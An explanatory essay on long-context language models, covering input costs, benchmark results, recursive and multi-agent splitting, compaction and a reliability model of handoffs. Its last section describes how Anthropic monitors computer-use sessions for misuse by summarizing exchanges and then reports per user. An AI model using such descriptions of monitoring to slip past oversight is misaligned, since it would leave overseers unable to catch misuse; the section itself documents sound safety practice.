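A model's context window has to hold both the input and the output. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, which leaves 128,000 for output. An average novel takes up about a seventh of that input limit. *War and Peace*, which Belcak and colleagues estimate at about 753,000 tokens, also fits. Neither *War and Peace* nor *Great Expectations* would have fitted into Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window.

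### Why a long input costs more

Nearly all current language models process each token by comparing it with the tokens before it, an operation called attention. An input of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons, or about 8.8 billion for the average novel. The book project's whole tree needed about 470 million, a nineteenth as many, if each of its 224 calls filled its window.

The single call takes less than 19 times as much computation as the tree, because each token also needs a fixed amount of computation, however long the input is, and the tree made the model read more tokens. Each leaf task included earlier summaries, so the calls could add up to about 459,000 tokens, against 133,000 for one reading of the book. But comparisons take up a larger share of the computation as the text gets longer. *War and Peace* is less than six times as long as the average novel but needs about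 32 times as many comparisons.

Long inputs also raise the cost by using more memory. A model stores a record of every earlier token while it writes, and the larger that record is, the fewer requests a server can handle at once. Belcak and colleagues measured how fast three open models produced text on rented chips and converted the speeds into prices. With a context window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each token of output cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and seven times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Some developers reduce the work by limiting attention in some layers. Gemma 4, for example, mixes layers that attend only to the last 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to the full context.

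Prices do not always reflect these costs. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for requests above 272,000 tokens, so the average novel costs $1.33 to read and *War and Peace* about $15. Anthropic once added a similar surcharge of up to 100% above 200,000 tokens but has since dropped it, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows*. At Opus 4.6's flat rate, *War and Peace* costs less than $4, even though the last chapter may cost more to process than the first.

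### Accepted length and usable length

A model's usable context length depends on the task and on how many errors the user can tolerate.

In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model receives a long conversation in which a user has made the same request several times, perhaps for a poem on one subject, and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one of those requests. The hardest version has eight such requests. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of September 2026, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. Someone who needs a score of 90% on this task can therefore use about half of Sol's window and almost all of Astra's.

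These are the developer's own figures, and each is the best score at any level of reasoning effort, but the improvement is still large. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR, which it called the highest score of any frontier model at that length. Anthropic also wrote that "lossy summarization" was no longer needed for long inputs. One score on a retrieval test is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially a score so far below 100%.

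Other models lose accuracy well before the end of their windows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares answers to questions about documents at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the accuracy of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points. The most resilient, Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, fell from 93.9% to 82.7%, and by the study's measure it fabricated about 11% of its answers at 200,000 tokens.

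### Finding, combining and following

Different questions about a novel require different kinds of reading. A reader can find the colour of Anna's coat in a single sentence. Counting how often the heroine leaves a letter unopened requires finding every such scene, and missing one makes the count wrong. Working out who stole the cash box requires following a chain of facts, using each one to determine what to look for next: the clerk saw the coat, the coat was Anna's, but Tom had put it on.

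Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, tested these operations separately on small open models, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The strongest model found a planted item 74% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the text contained decoys that resembled the item. It scored 47% when combining items from several places and 60% when carrying out a calculation in steps. Reasoning through a chain of facts is therefore not always harder than collecting facts from several places, and even finding one item is hard when a text repeats itself, as novels do.

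The gap is clearer in a larger model tested on longer inputs. In GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, the model reads a long list of links between meaningless labels. It must either find every label that links directly to a given one, or start from one label and follow links outward for a set number of steps. With inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, scored 97.7% on finding direct links and 80.0% on following links outward. *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives these figures and adds that half the problems were too long for the version customers can use.

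The widest comparison is by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, who tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 tokens to a million. They used MRCR with eight requests for finding, a counting test for combining and GraphWalks for chains, and added more practical work such as answering questions and understanding code. For each operation they joined the scores at the different lengths into a curve and took its average height:

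average = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

where sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, and ℓ₀ and ℓₙ are the shortest and longest lengths. Because each length is twice the one before, the stretch from 512,000 tokens to a million carries half the weight in the average up to a million.

| Model and task | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding | 85.0 | 49.7 |
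| GPT-5.2, finding | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.2, finding the passages that answer a question | 74.9 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, finding, combining and chains together | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5, finding, combining and chains together | 89.4 | 78.6 |

The right-hand column includes the short inputs, so it understates the fall. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two averages imply a mean score of about 45 for finding on inputs between 128,000 and a million tokens. But a model that does poorly on one task at these lengths can still do well on another. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98 on inputs up to a million tokens when the task was to sort new items by following a long list of examples.

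Some of the decline is due to missing text rather than poorer reading. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was longer than a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, but part of the text had been removed from the longer inputs.

In ATLAS, scores for finding passages and answering questions from them fell most as the input grew longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* reports that scores for combining information fell most. One of its models, Qwen3 Coder, dropped from 93% to 61% on combining as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, but stayed at 82% for answers grounded in the documents. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because tests with similar names involve different tasks. For example, finding one of eight near-identical poems is much harder than finding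 a unique fact. The question-answering test in ATLAS also gives no credit unless the model names all the passages it needs, up to a limit. A model that finds each of four passages 90% of the time would find all four only 66% of the time if its misses were independent.

Difficulty can matter as much as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial inputs fixed at 128,000 tokens and on longer inputs from an existing benchmark. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but all fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The tests capped each output at 16,000 tokens. That isn't a reason to dismiss the result, but the cap is worth checking because it could have cut off some models while they were still reasoning. In an extreme example of how much a cap can matter, from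 Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same small model scored 0.08% on school mathematics when limited to eight tokens of output and 93% when allowed 1,024.

When any detail may be needed for the answer, reading everything has an advantage over reading a selection. In the puzzles in *AgentLongBench* (2026), a model must deduce an answer from a long record of earlier interactions, in which each step supplies a necessary clue. Programs that fetched only selected parts of the record lost clues and generally did worse than models that read all of it. Grok-4.1 scored above 50 at lengths up to two million tokens, but at one million Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30.

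GPT-6 Astra is newer than all the models in these comparisons, and its MRCR scores show that the earlier figures for finding no longer describe the best models. OpenAI's announcement gives no long-context figures for combining or for chains, so it is less clear how much models have improved at those.

### Comparisons on whole books

Tests that use planted facts or lists of links are easy to score, but they don't measure how well a model reads a novel. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 used real books, most of them too recent for the models to have memorized.

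*BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of summarizing 100 books. In hierarchical summarization, the model summarized pieces of a book and then merged the summaries, as in the book project. In the second method, the model kept a running summary and revised it after each new piece. Merging gave more coherent summaries, but the running summaries kept more detail, which some readers preferred. Claude 2's running summaries became more coherent when it read 88,000 tokens at a time instead of about 2,000, presumably because it revised them far less often.

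The readers in that study looked for confusing sentences without reading the books, so a clear but false sentence could pass. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *FABLES* by hiring people who had already read the books to check 3,158 claims from the summaries. The summaries covered 26 books and were all made by merging. About 90% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries were faithful to the book, a much higher share than for the other models. Most of the false claims concerned events or a character's state, and refuting them often required reasoning from several parts of the story. The summaries also left out important events and gave too much weight to the ends of books, whereas readers in 2021 had complained of too much weight on the beginnings.

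Neither study compared merging with a single reading of the whole book. The best test would have one current model summarize new novels both ways and have people who know the novels check every claim. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Ou and Lapata's 2025 experiments mainly tested what to give the model that does the merging.

Huang and colleagues left open-ended summaries out of ATLAS because they are hard to score. They considered measures of word overlap too weak, and a model's verdicts change from one version to the next. Human checking is slow and needs a steady supply of unfamiliar books. As a result, nobody can yet measure how much better a 2026 model summarizes a novel in one reading than in pieces. A single reading removes known causes of error, such as separating a passage from the scene that explains it, and scores for finding information suggest that the best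 models can now use most of the text. It would be surprising if splitting still gave better summaries of a book of average length, but that is an inference from other tasks.

### Models as judges of long texts

A model writing a summary can leave out anything it is unsure of, but a judge has to check every claim in the summary, including mistakes it would not have made itself. If a summary says that a novel's heroine never opens her father's letters, one scene in which she opens a letter would refute this, but the judge would have to read the whole novel to confirm it. To notice an omission, the judge also has to know what was important enough to include.

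Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of judgement in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, with a benchmark called NoCha. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about them, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. A model read the entire book, judged each claim separately, and got credit only if it was right about both, so it couldn't score well by calling everything true. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 55.8% right, while human readers found the task easy. Models did better when a single sentence was enough to check a claim than when they had to consider the whole story, and they often gave wrong reasons for right verdicts.

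If GPT-4o's mistakes on the two claims in a pair were independent, it was right about a single claim roughly 75% of the time. If a summary had 20 claims, two of them false, a judge with that accuracy would catch both false claims 56% of the time and would wrongly reject four or five of the true ones. Kim and colleagues also tried to replace their human readers with models, but even models given the whole book were unreliable at detecting the false claims.

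Those models are now two years old, and their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from a part of ATLAS with realistic questions about long documents, including multiple-choice questions about texts of up to two million words. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest combined score, 73.4%, with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 within two points. Choosing the right answer from four options resembles judging a claim, but one of the options is always right, and a judge of a free-form summary doesn't have that help.

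Researchers use models as judges in work on long texts, but mostly for an easier job. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained models with rewards from another model that marked answers right or wrong. A program could work out the correct answers in advance, so the judging model only had to compare a short reply with a known answer, without assessing the long text.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. The model must cite by number every line its answer relies on, so that a person can check those lines, and it gets full credit only if both the answer and the citations are right. In one example, a line says that Stuart is vegan, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. A model that answers "Stuart" but cites a different line may have guessed.

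On short texts, the leading models gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time, even when they had to combine two facts. In longer texts of up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens), they sometimes cited only part of the evidence when an answer depended on two lines. Their answers and citations also became much less reliable when the text contradicted what they had learned in training. This matters for judging fiction, where a king who died in real history may still be alive, or a real city may be in a different place. A model judging a correct summary of such a story can mark it down because it conflicts with the model's training.

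### The person who still has not read the book

A person comparing two summaries can now question a model that has the entire novel in its context window. She can ask who was wearing Anna's coat, which she couldn't do with the fixed tree, and then check the lines the model cites in the book. Wu and colleagues didn't let workers consult the book, partly because their model's context window was short, and that is no longer an obstacle.

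She still cannot tell from the cited lines whether the model should have cited others. If it cites the clerk who saw Anna's coat, the quotation is accurate but points to the wrong thief. The line about Tom putting the coat on is elsewhere in the book, and she has no reason to look for it. The tree at least left a record she could follow down to the passage. A summary from a single reading has no such record unless she asks for one, and then the model that wrote the summary also writes the record.

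Human readers have not become any faster. At the speed Wu and colleagues' workers read whole books, a person would need about 11 minutes to read everything that fits in GPT-3's context window and about 83 hours to read a full input for GPT-6 Astra.

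## Splitting long inputs as a way of running models

By 2025, splitting up tasks had come back as a way of getting work done. The procedure is similar to the one Wu and colleagues used for books, except that no person judges any of the parts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 used reinforcement learning to teach it to hand work to other agents, and that OpenAI has also trained models to work in groups. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as opening a file, and reads the result before taking the next.

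Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, built a typical system for everyday office and study tasks. A model splits a request into at most six subtasks and does them in order, passing on a short answer and any files from each one. It then combines the results, and a final check compares the product with the original request. On 104 tasks, which another model graded, the system scored 0.771 out of 1 with neither subtasks nor the final check, and the average task took 28 minutes. Adding only the check helped as much as adding only subtasks. Each raised the score to 0.804, but the check added two minutes to the average task while subtasks added ten. With both, the system scored 0.821 and the average task took 54 minutes.

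### Reading a text by writing code

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long text out of the model's context window altogether. A program stores the text as a variable in a Python session, and the model works on it by writing code:

1. The model receives a short description of its input, such as the length and the opening words.
2. It writes code that can search the text, cut it up, and send any piece to a fresh model call with a question about it.
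3. The program runs the code and keeps the results as variables. It shows the model only a short extract of whatever the code printed.
4. The model writes more code, and the loop continues until it has stored a final answer.

To count how often the heroine of a novel leaves a letter unopened, the model might write something like this:

```
found = empty list
for each slice of 2,000 words in the novel:
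    add ask_model("List every scene where she leaves
                   a letter unopened.", slice) to found
answer = number of scenes in found
```

An average novel would take 50 of these calls. The model that wrote the code would read only the novel's opening words and perhaps a few lines it had printed to check the layout. A scene that spans two slices might count twice or not at all, unless the code allows for this.

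Unlike the model in the book project, this one chooses the split to suit the question and can ask more questions after seeing the replies, as the 2018 proposals intended. Earlier agents could also call other models, but they had to write out each request, so they could delegate only a few, whereas a loop can send thousands. Under the prompt reproduced in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), printed output is cut off after about 20,000 characters, so the model has to pass longer stretches to other calls.

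The name "recursive language model" now has a second meaning. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model writes a marker that opens a subproblem, and a fresh instance sees only that subproblem. When the fresh instance finishes, its answer is added to the parent instance's text without the working. This version doesn't require a stored document or Python code.

### What the recursion added

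Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that differ in how much of the input they need. Some need a fixed number of files or documents, however large the collection is. OOLONG has questions such as how many entries in a list belong to a category, which require reading nearly every line. OOLONG-Pairs has questions that require finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. GPT-5 was the main model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls it made.

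| | Questions about code | Questions on 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length, in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5, whole input in one call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, summarizing as it reads | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
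| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The scores at the top left are low because the document collections and some of the code did not fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. The two columns on the right are more informative because those inputs did fit. GPT-5 could process the whole OOLONG-Pairs list of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of an average novel, in one call and still got almost nothing right.

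On the document questions, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 there once it had the documents in a file. It scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, where further levels of calls helped a lot. The test had only 50 questions for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs, so the small differences between levels on OOLONG mean little. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may get more out of a single reading.

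### Models that have to learn to split

Models write a lot of code in training, which helps them with this kind of recursion. Sandlund tested how well they split a text without code. Each agent could only read passages of its choice from the document or start a new copy of itself with a written task.

Most models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 only occasionally started copies, and sometimes gave a copy the original question unchanged. They also sometimes tried to read the entire document despite having information that it would not fit. Claude Opus 4.6 did assign parts of the document to copies, but it built such large trees that 100 questions cost $300, and it still overcounted. Sandlund concludes that models have a "weak prior" for splitting, meaning little built-in tendency to do it well, because neither pretraining nor later training for agents teaches it.

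Sandlund then trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on worked examples of splitting, with each agent limited to 8,000 tokens. If order does not matter, as in counting, an agent gives each half of its range to a copy of itself, and the copies keep splitting until the pieces are short enough to read. If order matters, an agent reads one slice, updates a running record and passes the rest of the document to the next copy. To avoid errors at the cuts, each agent takes every item that begins in its range and reads past the end of the range until the last item is complete.

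One training question is to count the sections in which most sentences contain a proper noun. A section may span several ranges, so a copy that sees only part of it cannot answer yes or no. Each copy has to return the number of sentences with a proper noun and the number without, for each section in its range. The top-level agent has to work out in advance what the copies must report so that their answers can be combined, and include this in their instructions.

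On a version of OOLONG, the trained model scored 60.6% on documents of 10,000 tokens and 47.0% on documents of 320,000. GPT-5.4, given the whole document in one call, fell from 71.8% to 47.9%. Sandlund describes the two as equally strong on documents above 40,000 tokens, but the test had 30 questions at each length and could easily miss a real difference of ten points. The model was trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so its method did carry over to much longer ones. But on a task of finding the most common words, the trained model's score fell from 100% to 18% as documents grew, because the method it used to merge the counts lost information.

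### Carrying on from a short note

An agent's own history is also a long input. After an agent has spent several hours fixing a program, its history may include hundreds of commands and their output. Compaction replaces this history with a short written summary, and the model continues from that. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents, do this by default.

Belcak and colleagues tested how often a model can do this without losing accuracy. Whenever the history reached a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens, the model wrote a note, and a new conversation began with the original task and the note. The tests included fixing real bugs, working at a command line, answering questions from Wikipedia and handling customer requests. Compared with keeping the full history, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points and GPT 5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4.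 Each model lost more than two points in at most five of the 22 settings.

In the most extreme version, the model updated its note after each action and started again with an empty history. Compared with keeping the full history, this changed the share of bugs fixed in one collection from 70.0% to 70.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 84.4% to 82.4% for GPT 5.6 Sol.

These results are good evidence that capable agents rarely need their whole history in context, but some of the tests hardly required compaction. With the full history, Opus 4.5's median bug fix reached only 32,000 tokens, and GPT 5.6 Sol's reached 18,000, so at the loosest threshold, 36,000 tokens, the models typically never wrote a note. Both models did worse than their baselines in all four settings on the Wikipedia questions, which required facts from two to 15 articles. Weaker models can also fail badly. Qwen 3 Coder Next fixed 53.0%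 of the bugs with its full history but only 3.6% under the tightest limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between notes.

The estimated savings of two to nine times assume that the price falls as the context window gets smaller. At retail prices, the tightest limit raised the cost of GPT 5.6 Sol's bug fixes from $168 to $203, because the model processed more new input and wrote more output.

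Belcak and colleagues found that the best notes repeated the task almost word for word, recorded the current plan, and kept only the facts that the remaining work would need, rather than summarizing what had happened. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that their model kept more useful information when it was told the question in advance. Even a good note can leave out something that turns out to matter. If an agent tosses a coin a thousand times, for example, a note of fixed length cannot keep every result, and the agent may later have to report the result of toss 412. Belcak and colleagues would store the complete history in a file, which works if the agent knows there is something to look up.

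### Reading only what the question needs

For long documents, Belcak and colleagues used the same idea. They compared a model that received the whole input with an agent that had the input as files, searched them for words and read short passages around the matches. Opus 4.5's scores changed by between −0.4 and +40.0 points over seven benchmarks, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. Five of the benchmarks show the pattern:

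| Task | Opus 4.5, whole input | Opus 4.5, selected passages | GPT 5.6 Sol, whole input | GPT 5.6 Sol, selected passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on long documents (LongBench v2) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Questions across several reports, legal cases or papers (LOONG) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Reasoning across sets of real documents (AA-LCR) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
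| Finding one planted sentence | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| Reasoning from facts planted in book text (BABILong) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of selective reading. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, so its score for the whole input partly reflects text it could not read. The agents also wrote much more, which gave them far more room to reason. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 wrote about 4,000 tokens per question when it searched and about 200 when it had the whole input. On LongBench v2 it wrote about the same amount both ways, and its accuracy hardly changed. But extra writing does not explain all of the benefit. In a test of collecting 32 marked numbers from a text, Opus 4.5 wrote less when searching and still gave perfect answers more often (81.2% against 65.1%).

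The agents' conversations stayed about the same length however long the documents were. Belcak and colleagues infer that the questions needed little of the text, and conclude that a long input does not by itself require a long context. That is reasonable for questions of this kind, but a person judging a summary often asks other kinds. To confirm that a heroine never opens her father's letters, an agent can search for "letter" and check every match, but it will miss a scene that says only that she breaks a seal and reads. It also has no word to search for when it needs to find what the summary left out. The question about the 32 marked numbers does not settle this either, because although the answer needs all of them, the marks make them easy to find.

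Belcak and colleagues also appeal to Alan Turing's argument that anything computable can be computed by taking in a limited amount at a time. An agent could read a novel in slices and keep notes, so a short context does not make any judgement impossible. But the agent must decide on each page what to write down, before it knows how the book ends. The argument also depends on the machine making no mistakes in its notes. Belcak and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out tasks that benefit from a long context. The puzzles in *AgentLongBench* may be such tasks, since fetching selected parts of a record usually did worse on them than reading all of it.

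### One agent or several

Whether it pays to divide work among several agents is in dispute. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue for a single agent from a result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything one agent has in its context, and M the messages that several agents would pass among themselves. The messages come from C, so

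I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the page with the red coat is in C but the message says only that Anna stole the cash box, no later agent can recover Tom from the message. An agent with all of C can do anything the group can, since it could write the same message to itself and answer from that. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the group's.

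The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models do not, and that several agents, each reading a short part well, may pass on more information than a single agent extracts from the whole input.

They tested four models on questions that need several facts, giving a single agent the same number of reasoning tokens as a whole group. One group had a planner divide the question into steps, another debated, and others worked in parallel. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent's score was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, against 37.6% for the planner's group and 38.0% for the debaters. Many earlier claims that groups do better came from comparisons that did not hold the amount of reasoning equal. However, these questions involve little text,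 so they did not put much strain on a single agent's use of its context.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, provide the best-known case for splitting. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They assigned each move to a fresh agent, which received only the overall strategy and the current positions of the disks. The program called the model several times for each move, counted each answer as a vote, and accepted the first move to lead the others by a set number of votes. The system made every move correctly. If each accepted move had a one-in-a-million chance of error, a complete run would succeed only about 35% of the time.

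*LEAD* (2026) calls this kind of splitting atomic decomposition. Agents do not see earlier moves, so earlier mistakes in the reasoning cannot mislead them. The method suits the puzzle because the list of disk positions passed between agents contains everything a later move could depend on. The method also relies on a known strategy. The result shows that models can carry out a very large number of small steps, but it provides little evidence about whether they can divide a task that has no such list.

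### When a handoff is worth its cost

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) combine both sides of the dispute in one model of reliability. They treat a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. A fresh agent starts with a short context but relies on its predecessor's summary, which causes handoff loss. Splitting is more reliable when the context-related errors it avoids exceed this loss.

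To add up risks, they express each step's chance of failure ε as

loss = −log(1 − ε)

so that a loss of 0.02 is close to a 2% chance of failure, and the chance that every step succeeds is e raised to minus the total loss. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger of transactions, one per step, with numbers chosen for illustration. The task takes 1,000 tokens to describe and each transaction adds 400. The loss on a step with c tokens in context is 0.002 + 0.000005c. A summary is 300 tokens long, and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02.

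For a single agent, step t has 1,000 + 400t tokens in context and a loss of 0.007 + 0.002t. Over 50 steps the total is

50 × 0.007 + 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 0.35 + 2.55 = 2.90

and the chance of success is about 5.5%. If a fresh agent handles each transaction, the first has 1,400 tokens in context and a loss of 0.009. Each of the others has 1,700 tokens, with a loss of 0.0105 for the step and 0.02 for the handoff. The total is

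0.009 + 49 × 0.0305 ≈ 1.50

and the chance of success is about 22%.

From the twelfth transaction on, the next step is riskier for the single agent than for a fresh one. By then the chain of fresh agents has already paid for 11 handoffs, so it does not overtake the single agent until the ledger has 22 transactions. It also pays for handoffs more often than it needs to. For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

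√(2 × handoff loss / loss added by each further step) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5

Agents that each handle five transactions do better than either alternative in all of these cases:

| Transactions | Chance of success, one agent | One transaction per agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

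If errors did not increase with context at all, no handoff would be worthwhile, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion. In the Tower of Hanoi, handoffs lose almost nothing because each agent passes on the exact position of every disk, so even one step per agent makes sense. In the same model, if errors grew half as fast with context, one-step agents would overtake the single agent at 42 transactions instead of 22, and if errors grew a tenth as fast, at 202. A better language model therefore raises the length at which splitting starts to help. Splitting would not help at any length only if the language model's errors stopped growing with context or grew too little to outweigh the handoff losses.

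The voting that Meyerson and colleagues used helps with random slips, but not when all the calls make the same mistake. Anchan and Sen give the example of a step that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between calls. In the simplest version of their model, even an unlimited number of votes leaves a failure rate of about 0.7%, which is tolerable for a short task but far too high for one with a million steps.

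In this model, a single agent that compacts its history counts as several agents, because after each compaction it starts a fresh context from a summary of the previous one.

How the task is split also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which experts designed a split for a task about investors' transactions, which appeared within long price tables. With that split, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Six programs that designed their own splits gained at most 6.6 points, and many of them in effect asked for several answers instead of dividing the work. GPT-4o scored about 22 with or without the experts' split, presumably because it could not do the individual steps reliably.

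### The test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then measured how a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, handled such a ledger. The model had to keep a running balance, and some entries gave the number of a transaction three to 12 places earlier instead of stating an amount. The share of transactions it got wrong rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000.

The increase depends on the task and on what counts as an error. In an earlier trial, the same model was given short arithmetic problems preceded by irrelevant text. Its arithmetic was about as good after 63,000 tokens as after 107 tokens. But after 63,000 tokens, about a quarter of its replies did not follow an instruction, placed at the very top of the input, to finish with an answer in a certain format. Those replies usually contained the right answer, but a program looking for the required line would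 have recorded them as failures.

Anchan and Sen used the measured error rates and a separate measurement of handoff loss to predict that agents handling five transactions each would begin to outperform the other system at about ten transactions. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers of each length. The predictions concern runs in which the model got every scored transaction right and passed on every balance correctly. They exclude percentage fees because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong.

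| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, five-step agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

Splitting did better at all three lengths, and each prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. This supports the model's general shape more than its exact figures. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after finishing the runs. Their central estimate was that splitting starts to do better at ten transactions, with a range of six to 27. All three tested lengths were above ten, so the experiment didn't show the switch. Handoff loss was also estimated so imprecisely that it could have been zero. The experiment covered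 one task and one small language model with little room to reason. A model that reads long contexts well might need a much longer ledger before splitting helped.

The handoffs were also unusually easy to get right. The instructions told each agent to write down the balance, every amount still on hold, and the number and value of the last 12 transactions, and no entry depended on one further back than that. An agent that followed the instructions was therefore unlikely to leave out anything the next agent needed. Someone summarizing the first chapters of a novel has no such list and may omit a detail that matters later.

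## Monitoring and grading that still work in pieces

Developers and outside investigators still judge AI systems by splitting material into pieces, mostly when there is too much for one person or model to read. They do this to look for misuse, reconstruct incidents and grade long work. Their judgements lead to bans, reports and benchmark scores, not to rewards for a model in training.

### Summaries of summaries for catching misuse

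In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks it to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single request looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that scores one exchange at a time cannot distinguish them.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors computer use. A model first summarizes each exchange between a user and Claude, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. A second model call then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the kinds of use and the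 possible harms, citing typical exchanges. It also assigns a level of harm, which helps decide whether a person reviews the case.

The reviewer starts with the report. If she agrees that it points to a violation, she opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other requests. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban, and the findings help Anthropic decide where it needs more automatic safeguards. Sumers and colleagues do not mention using the findings to train Claude.

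The procedure resembles a two-level version of the book project's tree, but the model is told what to look for. Each summary must state the user's purpose and the outcome, so 300 clicks on advertisements leave 300 records of clicking on advertisements. In a novel, by contrast, the small details that make up a theme could drop out of every summary. The instructions also ask the model to flag obvious harms that are not on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover.

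Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful and 98% complete enough, allowing for minor faults. The reports on users contain more inference and are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable, and they tested the reports' harm ratings against reviewers' verdicts, but they give no figures.

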